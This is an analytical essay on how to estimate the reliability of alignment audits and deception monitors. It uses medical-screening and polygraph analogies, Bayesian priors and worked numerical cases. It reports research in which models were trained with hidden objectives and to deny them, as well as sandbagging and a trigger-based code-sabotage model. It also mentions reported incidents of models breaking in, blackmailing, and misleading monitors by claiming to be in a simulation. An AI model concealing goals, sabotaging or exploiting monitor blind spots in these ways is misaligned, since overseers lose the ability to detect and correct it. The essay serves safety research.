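### Auditing models with planted faults

The remaining approach is to create cases by training a model organism. Researchers choose the fault that the training is intended to produce, then give the model to investigators who don't know what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective.

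Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. Its test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

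The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess to it. The milder method gave the model replies to copy that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. They trained four models for each of the 14 behaviours, one for each combination of instilling method and training against confession, which made 56 models in total.

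The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The success rate was 35.5% with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

The interpretability tools did less well. On models trained with documents and the milder method, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering a model towards honesty lowered the success rate overall, to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

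Internal evidence sometimes made a large difference. The investigator discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features, and 14 with activation oracles. In another case, a model cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never worked out what was wrong. The sensitivity of an interpretability tool therefore depends partly on who interprets its output.

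These percentages don't measure the sensitivity of an audit, because the investigator knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and had to name that behaviour, which is harder than flagging a model as suspect. The experiment included no sound models, so it gives no false-positive rate either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models in a blind audit at the UK AI Security Institute. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, then two of five after they were allowed to train the models.

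AuditBench shows more clearly how much the estimate depends on how researchers build the cases. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder method, compared with 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stronger method, even though the 14 behaviours were the same. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future frontier models. They also warn that narrow extra training can leave traces that make a planted fault easier to find than one that emerged gradually.

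### Three detections and a miss

In April 2026, Anthropic reported four exercises in which it tried its own audits on deliberately misaligned models. The audits detected the misaligned models in the first three exercises and missed the one in the fourth.

The model in the fourth exercise put flaws into code, but only after a pattern of use that the audit did not reproduce. Anthropic had chosen a behaviour that would be hard to find by auditing, but had not trained the model to deny it. Its routine monitoring caught the behaviour, and its checks on training data flagged the data used to produce it. Anthropic considers the audit's miss consistent with its general view that an audit may overlook behaviour that occurs rarely or never during tests and pilot use.

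Three detections in four is an observed rate of 75%. It happens to equal the invented sensitivity in the worked case, but four exercises are far too few to establish that figure. Let s be the audit's true sensitivity, and suppose that before the exercises every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). If the exercises are independent, the probability of three detections and one miss is proportional to s³(1 − s). Scaled so that the total probability is 1, this becomes 20s³(1 − s). The probability that s lies below some value x is then

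5x⁴ − 4x⁵

The formula gives 2.5% when x is about 0.28 and 97.5% when x is about 0.95, so the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 95% for the sensitivity and from about 5% to 72% for the miss rate. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.1875, so there is roughly a one in five chance that the audit catches fewer than half of misaligned models. Anthropic would need about 70 exercises to estimate a sensitivity near 75% to within ten percentage points.

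Even this wide interval assumes that the exercises were alike, as if Anthropic had drawn four balls from the same urn. They were not. Besides the miss, Anthropic describes four earlier pieces of work, one more than its count of exercises allows for:

| Models audited | Source of the misalignment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model | Training meant to make it subtly misaligned and hard to catch | Human investigators found the fault |
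| Claude Sonnet 3.5 models | Prompts telling them to behave oddly | The automated audit found the behaviour 7 times out of 10 |
| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models | Realistic variants of Anthropic's normal training | The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparison models |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models | Training to undermine Anthropic, with no training to conceal it | A human and an AI auditor found all three and flagged neither of two sound models |
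| The most recent model | Training to cause harm only after a certain pattern of use | Missed |

The Haiku model is the one Marks and colleagues audited, so it counts as a detection even though one of the four teams failed.

Counting individual cases instead would overstate the precision of the estimate. It gives 15 detections out of 19 and, by the same calculation, an interval of 56% to 91%. But the ten prompted cases share one underlying model and one auditing method, so a blind spot in the method may affect several of them at once.

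The exercises would also have to be representative of the misaligned models a developer might produce. Only the Haiku model had extensive training to make its fault hard to discover, and it is much less capable than the models Anthropic now has to judge. Because the audits were largely behavioural, even a precise estimate from them would mostly measure how well auditors find misalignment by questioning and watching a model. A developer would learn little from it about how far to trust a clean reading of the activations.

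### Easy cases and hard cases

Medical researchers have names for several of these faults, and remedies for some. *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, examines why many tests that doctors had welcomed later proved valueless. One reason was that the first studies had used too narrow a range of patients, a fault called spectrum bias. A test that separates people with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers may do much worse with early cancers, or with patients who have some other illness. One of the paper's examples is carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker that had at first seemed promising as a test for bowel cancer.

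An AI model that openly sabotages its developer is like an advanced cancer in that it is easier to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit catches 95% of blatantly misaligned models and 20% of well-hidden ones. If three-quarters of the model organisms in a study are blatant, the measured sensitivity will be about 76%. If only a quarter of the misaligned models that the developer might produce are blatant, the audit's sensitivity on those models will be about 39%. The difference comes entirely from the mix of models, because the detection rate for each type is the same in both calculations.

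The real mix of cases may well be harder to detect. Anthropic points out that training penalises misaligned behaviour whenever it shows, so misalignment that was active during training and remains at the final audit is more likely to be careful or covert. But misalignment that arises only in rare circumstances may never have come up in training. It could then be quite open when it appears, but auditors would have to find the right circumstances.

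The usual remedy is to report sensitivity separately for easy and hard cases, as AuditBench does for its training methods. A developer can then use the figure for the type of case it fears instead of an average. The range of sound models also matters. Taylor and colleagues gave some of theirs distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, which caused false positives in deception probes. An audit tested only on sound models without such habits would have seemed more reliable.

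### Cases that nobody investigates

Patients with a positive screening result usually have a biopsy, while most of those with a negative result go home. Cancers missed in the patients who go home are not recorded, so the screen's sensitivity is overestimated. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes showed how to correct for this verification bias in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983).

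The invented audit from the worked case, scaled up to 10,000 models, illustrates the correction. The audit flags 640 models, of which 150 are misaligned, and clears 9,360, of which 50 are misaligned. Suppose the developer investigates all the flagged models and a random tenth of the cleared ones, and always reaches the right conclusion. It will find 150 misaligned models in the first group and about 5 in the second. Dividing 150 by 155 gives a sensitivity of 97%. But each misaligned model found in the random tenth represents ten cleared ones, so the developer should count 50 misses, and dividing 150 by 200 gives the correct 75%. If it had investigated no cleared models, the apparent sensitivity would have been 100%.

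The method requires that, given the audit result and any other recorded facts, the choice of which cleared cases to investigate be independent of whether they are misaligned. Drawing cleared cases at random meets this condition, but picking the ones that seem suspicious does not.

The search for further cybersecurity incidents shows how hard it is to avoid verification bias at scale. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, turned up three incidents. Staff found the fourth only because they came across more transcripts while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Scanning for internet access is a sensible way to look for break-ins over the internet, but because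 Claude did not review the other 472 million or so transcripts, its review could not show how many incidents, if any, the scan had missed.

Random checks are feasible for transcripts. During the development of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that AI monitors and graders had already scored. They chose a substantial minority of these at random or in other ways that did not depend on the scores, and reported few important misses. This is the right kind of check, but it can easily overlook events that occur once in a million transcripts.

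The same remedy is not feasible for whole models. In the worked case, 5 of every 936 cleared models are misaligned, so a developer would have to investigate about 560 cleared models to have a 95% chance of finding even one that is misaligned. The investigation would also have to detect misalignment that the audit missed.

### Working without a reference test

Statisticians can estimate a test's error rates when no reference standard exists. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter set out the classic method in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). It treats the true condition as a hidden, or latent, class and infers the error rates from how often two imperfect tests agree.

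Suppose a developer runs a probe and a text monitor on many models. For each model, both tests raise a flag, only the probe does, only the monitor does, or neither does. The shares of these four outcomes add up to 100%, so they provide three independent numbers. That isn't enough to determine the five unknowns: the share of models that are misaligned, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. But a second group of models, with a different share misaligned, provides three more numbers and adds only one unknown, its own share. With six numbers for six unknowns, the developer can solve for all of them.

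This works only if the error rates are the same in both groups. A developer might compare models from its normal training with models from training that is known to have rewarded cheating. The second group would probably contain more misalignment, but that misalignment would perhaps also be more blatant. Both tests would then have a higher sensitivity in the second group, and this spectrum bias would undermine the calculation.

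The method also assumes that when one test misses a misaligned model, the other is no more likely to miss it too, and that the same holds for false alarms on sound models. This is doubtful for AI models, because whatever hides a fault from one test may hide it from another. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written claim that it was in a simulation contributed to Anthropic's first, milder verdict. When Anthropic later tried new monitors on the transcript, those that read the model's reasoning missed the incident because they accepted the same claim.

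Suppose, as an extreme example with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 models are blatantly misaligned, 10 are misaligned but well hidden, and the rest are sound. The probe and the monitor both flag the 10 blatant models and nothing else. Because the two tests never disagree, the calculation gives an estimate of 10 misaligned models and perfect accuracy for both tests. Each test actually catches only 10 of the 20 misaligned models, a sensitivity of 50%. Testing a second group with the same split between blatant and hidden cases would not reveal the error.

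Tests may agree because they detect something other than misalignment. The deception probes in Gupta and colleagues' experiment responded to sarcasm. Two such probes would agree about sarcastic text, and sarcasm could be mistaken for the hidden condition. Statisticians can allow for dependence between tests, but this adds unknowns, so they need more tests or further assumptions about the errors they want to measure.

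Latent-class estimation is more plausible for transcripts because they are plentiful, especially if the two tests use different information, such as activations and visible actions. It would give an error rate per transcript, but there is too little data to do the same for whole models. If 2% of models were misaligned, as in the worked case, a sample of 30 would contain no misaligned models more than half the time.

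## How likely misalignment is before and after the test

The 2% prior in the worked case is invented, like the audit's error rates, but it affects the answer more. The table below varies only the prior. The audit stays the same, so a flag always multiplies the odds of misalignment by 15 and a clearance multiplies them by about 0.26.

| Prior (invented) | Posterior after a flag | Posterior after a clearance |
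|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 23% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 79% | 6% |

A flagged model with a prior of 0.1% is less likely to be misaligned than a cleared model with a prior of 20%. At 0.1%, the audit raises about 67 false alarms for each misaligned model it catches, while at 20% it catches nearly four misaligned models for each false alarm. The prior must be above 1 in 16, or about 6%, for a flagged model to be more likely misaligned than aligned.

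Doctors and security screeners have long used imperfect tests to look for something rare. To set a prior, they usually start from the base rate, the share of the tested group that has the condition.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US Department of Energy used polygraphs (lie detectors) to screen employees at its laboratories for spies. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this practice and calculated the results of screening a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. The calculation assumed an accuracy index (the same quantity as AUROC) of 0.90, which is higher than the council expected of real polygraph screening.

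| Threshold | Spies who fail | Other employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

A threshold that catches eight of the ten spies also implicates about 200 loyal employees for each spy caught. Setting the threshold so that only 39 loyal employees fail lets eight of the ten spies pass.

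Failing the stricter test is strong evidence that someone is a spy, because 20% of spies fail it and only 0.39% of other employees do. The likelihood ratio is about 51, more than three times the ratio for a flag in the worked case. Yet 39 of the 41 people who fail are innocent, because loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1.

If 10,000 criminal suspects take the same test and half of them are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council therefore warns that a polygraph's success in criminal investigations doesn't justify using it for screening. The same caution applies to deception probes. In AgentDecept, 37 of the 332 runs contained a falsification. If falsification is much rarer in ordinary use, a larger share of a probe's alarms will be false there, even with the same error rates.

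The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. An agency that used them anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The council pointed out that doctors can use imperfect screening tests when they have a more accurate test for the patients who screen positive, but no such test exists for people who fail a polygraph. Alignment audits have the same weakness, since there is no more accurate test to confirm misalignment.

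### Breast screening in Sweden

Mammography shows what an imperfect test can achieve when a reliable follow-up exists. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening either with AI support or with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each X-ray. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,027 recalls for further tests and 262 detected cancers among the 52,872 women who had standard screening. That is about 19 recalls and 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so about 26% of the recalled women had cancer.

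In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) also counted cancers diagnosed after a clear screen, about 1.8 per 1,000 women. Standard screening had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

These results are close to the worked case, where the invented audit catches 75% of misaligned models and 23% of its flags are correct. But only 0.7% of the women had cancer, while 2% of models in the worked case are misaligned. Mammography's flags are correct about as often because its false-positive rate is less than a third of the audit's. A developer that thought misalignment was rarer than 2% would likewise need an audit with a lower false-positive rate for the same share of its flags to be correct.

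AI support raised the share of recalled women who had cancer to about 30%, with 338 cancers detected from 1,110 recalls among 53,043 women screened. Sensitivity rose to 80.5%, and the false-positive rate stayed at 1.5%.

### Why people overrate alarms

People often neglect the base rate when they interpret a test, and medical training doesn't reliably prevent this. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, most of them doctors. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The median estimate of the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 healthy people also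 test positive.

The practitioners also did badly on a more realistic question, about a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors for breast cancer. After a positive mammogram, their median estimate of her chance of having cancer was 50%, while the evidence supported 3–9%. That range is lower than in the Swedish trial because the woman's prior risk was lower and the survey's experts gave a positive mammogram a smaller likelihood ratio. Much of the error came from the practitioners' estimates before the test, which had a median of 5% when the evidence supported 0.2–0.3%. After a negative mammogram the median was still 5%, though the result should have lowered it.

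More recently, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. On a score that also took confidence into account, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students, but senior physicians did better than junior ones. The sample was small, but the result fits decades of earlier research.

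Showing counts instead of odds helps readers somewhat. In a randomised trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, medical and psychology students correctly interpreted a positive test 36.2% of the time with counts of people and 21.6% of the time with odds and likelihood ratios. An audit report should therefore include a table of counts like the one in the worked case, even if the auditors calculate in odds. It should also state the posterior, because most of the students' answers were still wrong with counts.

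These studies did not test people who decide whether to release AI models, but there is little reason to expect those people to do better than doctors. AI developers rarely learn later whether a model was misaligned, whereas doctors often find out whether a patient was ill.

### Where a prior could come from

A hospital can estimate a disease's base rate from past patients. The National Research Council could set a rough upper limit even for spies in the FBI. It knew of one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. If the true number were ten times as high, the base rate would still be only 0.01%. An AI developer has far fewer past models to count, and it can't be sure that the ones it considers aligned really were.

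The prior also depends on the type of fault. The council thought that leaking classified information was probably far more common than espionage. In assessing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes coherent misaligned goals, which a model would pursue across many situations and try to hide, from context-dependent misalignment, in which a model would take on a dangerous goal only in certain situations. Anthropic considers its case against context-dependent misalignment weaker than its case against coherent misaligned goals. A developer should therefore set a separate prior for each fault and combine it with the audit's error rates for that fault.

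The record of earlier models can inform the prior probability that a new model is misaligned. Anthropic argues that if Claude Opus 4.5 or its predecessors had coherent misaligned goals, their wide use, including for fairly high-stakes work, would probably have produced warning signs. Anthropic saw none, and it considered Opus 4.6 similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capability.

A model's training incentives are also evidence of how likely it is to be misaligned. Anthropic had Opus 4.5 rate the exercises used to train models by reward, from 0 to 100, on how much they might encourage a model to seek power or influence in the wider world. None of the exercises it managed to rate scored above 18. This is somewhat reassuring about power-seeking, but it relies on one model's judgement. Anthropic also checked Mythos Preview's exercises for loopholes that rewarded cheating. It found and fixed many,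 but found others only after the model had trained on them.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate, from a review of training data, the probability that extra training will meaningfully increase a fault such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model reads a set of the training examples and rates how strongly and broadly they push a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines this rating with the base rate of the fault and the target model's existing tendency towards it. Leading models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. Developers need this kind of probability, but an increase in deception or sycophancy is a much broader category than dangerous misalignment.

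Experiments with model organisms suggest that a slight accident in training is unlikely to create a model that schemes skilfully. Anthropic found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. One model that learned to cheat in training misbehaved inconsistently across settings. Others, trained to lie about certain subjects, readily admitted it when pressed. In Marks and colleagues' auditing game, the model needed intensive extra training before it stopped readily revealing its hidden objective. But these experiments mostly used models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence that the findings apply to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable.

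Theoretical arguments are less reassuring, because they describe ways misalignment could arise without leaving signs late in training. A model might keep bad behaviour it learned from its original training text, which Anthropic believes is why Claude models resorted to blackmail in some tests. Rewards for long-term planning might, in theory, teach a model to seek power even if every rewarded outcome was harmless, because power is useful for many goals. A model that was already misaligned might deliberately behave well throughout training. These arguments are a reason for a developer not to set its prior probability of misalignment at zero, but they don't establish what that probability should be.

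Anthropic judged the chance that Opus 4.6 had dangerous coherent misaligned goals to be "very low", after considering both its audit and this background evidence. Readers could take that phrase to mean 0.1% or 2%. If a developer used "very low" as its prior, a flag in the worked case would lead to a posterior of 1.5% if the phrase meant 0.1%, and 23% if it meant 2%. A developer that puts its prior into words should also give at least a range of numbers. It should leave out of the prior any evidence it will later treat as part of the audit result, or it will count that evidence twice.

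### Laplace's rule

Suppose a developer has built 20 models and found none of them misaligned. Using the observed rate of zero as the prior would be a mistake, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change the developer's mind.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this problem. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) states that if an event has occurred m times in succession, the probability that it will occur again is (m + 1)/(m + 2). After 20 sound models, the probability that the next is sound is 21/22, so the probability that it is misaligned is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

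The rule starts from a uniform prior on p, the unknown rate at which the developer's methods produce misaligned models. The earlier estimate of the audit's sensitivity also started from a uniform prior. After 20 sound models, the probability density of p is 21(1 − p)^20 and the mean of p is 1/22. There is still a 5% chance that p is above 13%, which is quite a high rate of misalignment.

Zabell notes that John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed the rule. One weakness is its starting assumption, which implies a 50% chance that the developer's first model is misaligned and gives no weight to the possibility that the developer's methods never produce a misaligned model.

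Suppose instead that the developer starts by assigning a 50% chance to the possibility that its methods cannot produce a misaligned model, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the values of p. After 20 sound models, the chance that its methods can produce a misaligned model has fallen to 1/22. If they can, the chance that the next model is misaligned is also 1/22. The prior probability that the next model is misaligned is therefore 1/22 × 1/22, or about 0.2%. J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule with a similar aim in 1932.

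In the worked case, a flag raises the probability of misalignment from 4.5% to 42%, or from 0.2% to 3% with the lower prior. Both calculations use the same 20 models and the same audit, so the difference comes entirely from what the developer assumed before building any of the models.

Both calculations also depend on the developer having judged the earlier models correctly. Suppose the developer's only evidence that they were aligned is that the audit from the worked case cleared all 20. The audit could have missed some misaligned models, and allowing for this raises Laplace's estimate from 4.5% to about 6.2%. If the audit's sensitivity were only 28%, the estimate would be about 18%. Long experience of using the models without trouble would lower these estimates.

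The estimate would also double, to 2/22 or about 9%, if the developer decided that one of the 20 had been misaligned after all, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 after its break-in. Whether the developer should reclassify a model in this way depends on whether that kind of recklessness is the fault it is trying to estimate.

Laplace's rule assumes the new model is the same kind as the earlier ones. If only the four most recent models are similar enough to count, the rule gives a 1/6 chance of misalignment, or about 17%. That figure mostly reflects the starting assumption, because four cases are too few to outweigh it.

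### Can a developer rely on continuity?

The case for expecting a new model to be about as aligned as its predecessor is strongest when the two differ little and people have already used the predecessor extensively. Anthropic argued that the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were unlikely to have made alignment dramatically worse, and that it would probably have caught a smaller deterioration, such as slightly misaligned or only partly coherent goals. For a model to become misaligned and hide it well, several things would have to change at once. If they changed gradually, developers would have a chance to notice.

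But a model might conclude that it can't risk being caught, and do nothing suspicious for months after release. A clean record would then be weak evidence that the model is aligned. Anthropic thinks such caution is very unlikely in models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would expect earlier, clumsier failures to have revealed the danger. This argument is reasonable for models that are poor at concealment, but it weakens as models get better at it.

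Alignment can also change without a large change in capability or training methods. Anthropic says it can't completely rule out that someone might poison the training data or otherwise sabotage training. Successive models can also differ sharply in ways that affect testing. For example, when peralice told the models they were in a benchmark, Fable 5.2 changed its behaviour far more than Fable 5.1.

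Anthropic relied less on continuity when it assessed Mythos Preview, because the increase in capability over Opus 4.6 was larger than between its previous releases. This seems right, since continuity can justify a low prior for a minor update, but a large advance calls for a higher and wider range of priors. Developers therefore get the least help from their past record after a large advance, when they have the most reason to worry about misalignment and most need a good prior.

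### When the sensitivity is uncertain too

So far only the prior has varied, but the audit's sensitivity is also uncertain. Even on generous assumptions, Anthropic's four exercises with deliberately misaligned models supported a sensitivity range of about 28% to 95%. The table applies that range to the 2% prior and keeps the invented 5% false-positive rate.

| Sensitivity | Posterior after a flag | Posterior after a clearance |
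|---|---|---|
| 28% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 23% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.1% |

A clearance could reduce the probability of misalignment to a twentieth of the prior or hardly reduce it at all. The posterior after a clearance varies by a factor of about 14 because it depends on the miss rate, which runs from 5% to 72%. The posterior after a flag varies by a factor of less than 3 because it depends on the sensitivity, which varies much less in proportion. A developer that doesn't know how often its audit misses misaligned models can therefore learn something useful from a flag, but should be wary of treating a clearance as reassuring.

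If the developer needs a single figure, it can use the average sensitivity. For three detections in four exercises, Laplace's rule gives an average of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 67%. The posterior after a clean result is then about 0.7%, compared with 0.5% in the worked case. If the exercises were easier than the real problem, the true posterior would be higher.

### Agreeing on the evidence but not on the action

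Suppose three committee members must decide whether to release a model. Their prior probabilities of misalignment are 0.1%, 2% and 20%. They all accept that a flag has a likelihood ratio of 15, and all want to halt if the probability of misalignment is above 10%. This cutoff, also invented, is their action threshold, above which they expect halting to do less harm than releasing.

The audit flags the model, and the three members' estimates rise to 1.5%, 23% and 79%. One member still wants to release the model, and the other two want to halt. The member who wants to release it has taken the flag into account, raising their estimate almost fifteenfold, as the evidence requires. The most worried member's odds of misalignment were about 250 times the least worried member's before the audit, and that ratio is the same afterwards because a shared likelihood ratio multiplies everyone's odds by the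 same amount.

The members of this committee need to discuss why their priors differ. Arguing further about whether the flag is good evidence would not help. Perhaps one member trusts the record of earlier models and another thinks the new model is too different from them. An audit report can help by giving the likelihood ratio separately from any prior, so that readers can apply their own.

The members don't need to agree on an exact prior, though. With a threshold of 10%, anyone whose prior is between about 0.7% and 30% should halt after a flag and release after a clearance. The members with priors of 2% and 20% agree on what to do whatever the audit finds, even though one thinks misalignment is ten times as likely as the other does. A single audit can't change the decision for the member at 0.1%. A second flag of the same strength, from an independent test, would raise that member's estimate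 to about 18%, and all three would then halt.

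## Combining many transcripts and several methods

A deception probe flags a turn (one reply from the model) or a transcript (the record of a whole conversation or task), but the developer has to make a decision about the model. False alarms add up over a transcript. If each honest turn has an independent 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, 30 honest turns have about a 45% chance of triggering at least one. Over thousands of transcripts, even a perfectly honest model will trigger some alarms, so a single alarm is almost no evidence about the model. The developer has to consider the number of alarms and their causes.

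### Looking for rare deception

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 1% of honest transcripts and 60% of deceptive ones, and that the developer runs it on 10,000 transcripts. If the model is always honest, the detector flags about 100 transcripts. If the model deceives in 0.1% of its transcripts, the detector flags about 6 of the 10 deceptive ones and about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, for a total of about 106.

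An honest model's count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a difference of 6 is too small to notice. A count of exactly 106 is about 1.2 times as probable from the deceptive model as from the honest one. If the developer began with a 2% probability that its model deceives at this rate, the count would raise that probability to 2.4%.

Collecting more transcripts reduces the role of chance but not the uncertainty about the detector's false-positive rate. With a million transcripts, the two models would trigger about 10,000 and 10,590 alarms, a gap too large for chance to explain. But an honest model would also trigger about 10,600 if the false-positive rate were 1.06% instead of 1%. The developer would need to know that rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but some of the monitors that Gao tested on agents facing planted instructions missed their intended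 10% false-positive rate by 9 to 10 percentage points.

Two other changes have a much larger effect, as this table of invented numbers shows. The deceptive model is the same throughout, but it deceives in 5% of high-stakes situations, where it has more to gain.

| Test | Alarms, honest model | Alarms, deceptive model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary transcripts; flags 1% of honest and 60% of deceptive ones | 100 | 106 |
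| 10,000 ordinary transcripts; flags 0.01% of honest and 30% of deceptive ones | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 high-stakes transcripts; flags 1% of honest and 60% of deceptive ones | 10 | 40 |

The second test uses a stricter threshold and catches half as many lies, but four alarms are about 13 times as probable from the deceptive model as from the honest one. They would raise a 2% probability of deception to about 21%. Such a low false-positive rate is hard to establish. Under the rule that Gao uses for setting thresholds, the developer would need about 30,000 independent benign cases to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

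The third test separates the models best and uses a tenth as many transcripts. A developer can write high-stakes scenarios or search for them in real use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 for probes that recognise such situations in realistic data that differs from their training examples. The developer would still have to measure how often a probe raises false alarms on honest high-stakes transcripts, because it may react to the tense subject matter.

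The developer can also have someone read the flagged transcripts. In the first test, the deceptive model has 106 flagged transcripts out of 10,000, few enough for a small team to read. About 1 in 18 of those is truly deceptive, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a text-based detector for choosing which runs to review for false success, where an agent wrongly claims to have completed a task. When the detector flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. Those figures imply that about 7% of runs contained a false success. Where deception is much rarer than that, readers will have to reject many more false alarms for each real case.

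### A clean result from 10,000 transcripts

Suppose reviewers read every flagged transcript from the first test, judge each one correctly, and find no deception. If the model deceived in 0.1% of its transcripts, and the detector had an independent 60% chance of catching each case, the chance of this result would be about 0.25%. The developer's 2% probability would fall to about 0.005%.

But a sensitivity of 60% could also mean that the detector always catches 60% of the kinds of deception and never catches the rest. A model that used one of the other kinds would go undetected no matter how many transcripts were checked. A deceptive model would then have a 40% chance of producing a clean result, and that result would lower the 2% probability of deception only to about 0.8%.

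Real misses do cluster in this way. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the probe caught the model's false denials for business customers but not for free users. False alarms can cluster too. At the stricter of Gao's two thresholds, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging application Slack. The false-alarm rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall, though two alarms are too few to establish a pattern. Ten thousand transcripts of similar tasks may therefore provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent ones. Varying the situations and the detectors is more useful than adding similar transcripts.

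A clean result is also weak evidence against very rare deception. A model that deceived in one of every 100,000 transcripts would pass this test about 94% of the time, even if misses were independent.

### When two audits agree

When two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the worked case, which uses invented numbers, the prior probability is 2% (odds of 1 to 49) and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 15. Two flags from independent audits raise the odds to 225 to 49, a probability of about 82%. Two clearances reduce the probability from 2% to about 0.14%. One flag and one clearance raise it to about 7%.

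Two good audits will often agree because both detect misalignment, and that agreement is harmless. As in latent-class estimation, the requirement is only that a flag from one audit must not make a flag from the other more likely among misaligned models, or among sound ones. Statisticians call this conditional independence. When it fails, the audits are conditionally dependent, and the rule becomes:

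posterior odds = prior odds × LR of first result × LR of second result given the first

If the second audit always repeats the first one's verdict, right or wrong, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior stays at 23% however many times it agrees. If the two audits overlap only partly, the second adds some evidence, but less than an independent audit would. In the next table, the second audit still catches 75% of misaligned models regardless of the first audit's result, but it repeats some of the first audit's false alarms.

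| Share of the first audit's false alarms that the second repeats (invented) | Likelihood ratio of the second flag | Posterior after two flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 15 | 82% |
| 20% | 3.75 | 53% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 31% |

Each audit has the same error rates in every row, so testing the two separately would not reveal the difference. The developer would have to run both on the same sound models and count how often both are wrong about the same model.

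Agreement between two monitors is weaker evidence of a problem if they share false alarms, and weaker evidence that a model is sound if they share misses. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends acting on either alarm when the monitors miss different cases, and requiring both when their false alarms differ. With two independent copies of the invented audit, acting on either flag catches 94% of misaligned models but flags 9.75% of sound ones. Requiring both catches 56% and flags 0.25%. In the paper's test on a toy grammar task, requiring both alarms removed every false alarm and kept every true one. But the second monitor was a hand-written rule tuned to the same kinds of sentence, so this result is probably too favourable.

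People often treat overlapping evidence as independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mistake in a mathematical model of a person who receives advice from an AI system. The person and the AI system draw partly on the same information, but the person treats the advice as entirely new. Someone who accounted for the overlap correctly would never do worse on average for having the advice, but someone who ignores the overlap can, because the harm from double-counting the shared information may outweigh the benefit of the new information.

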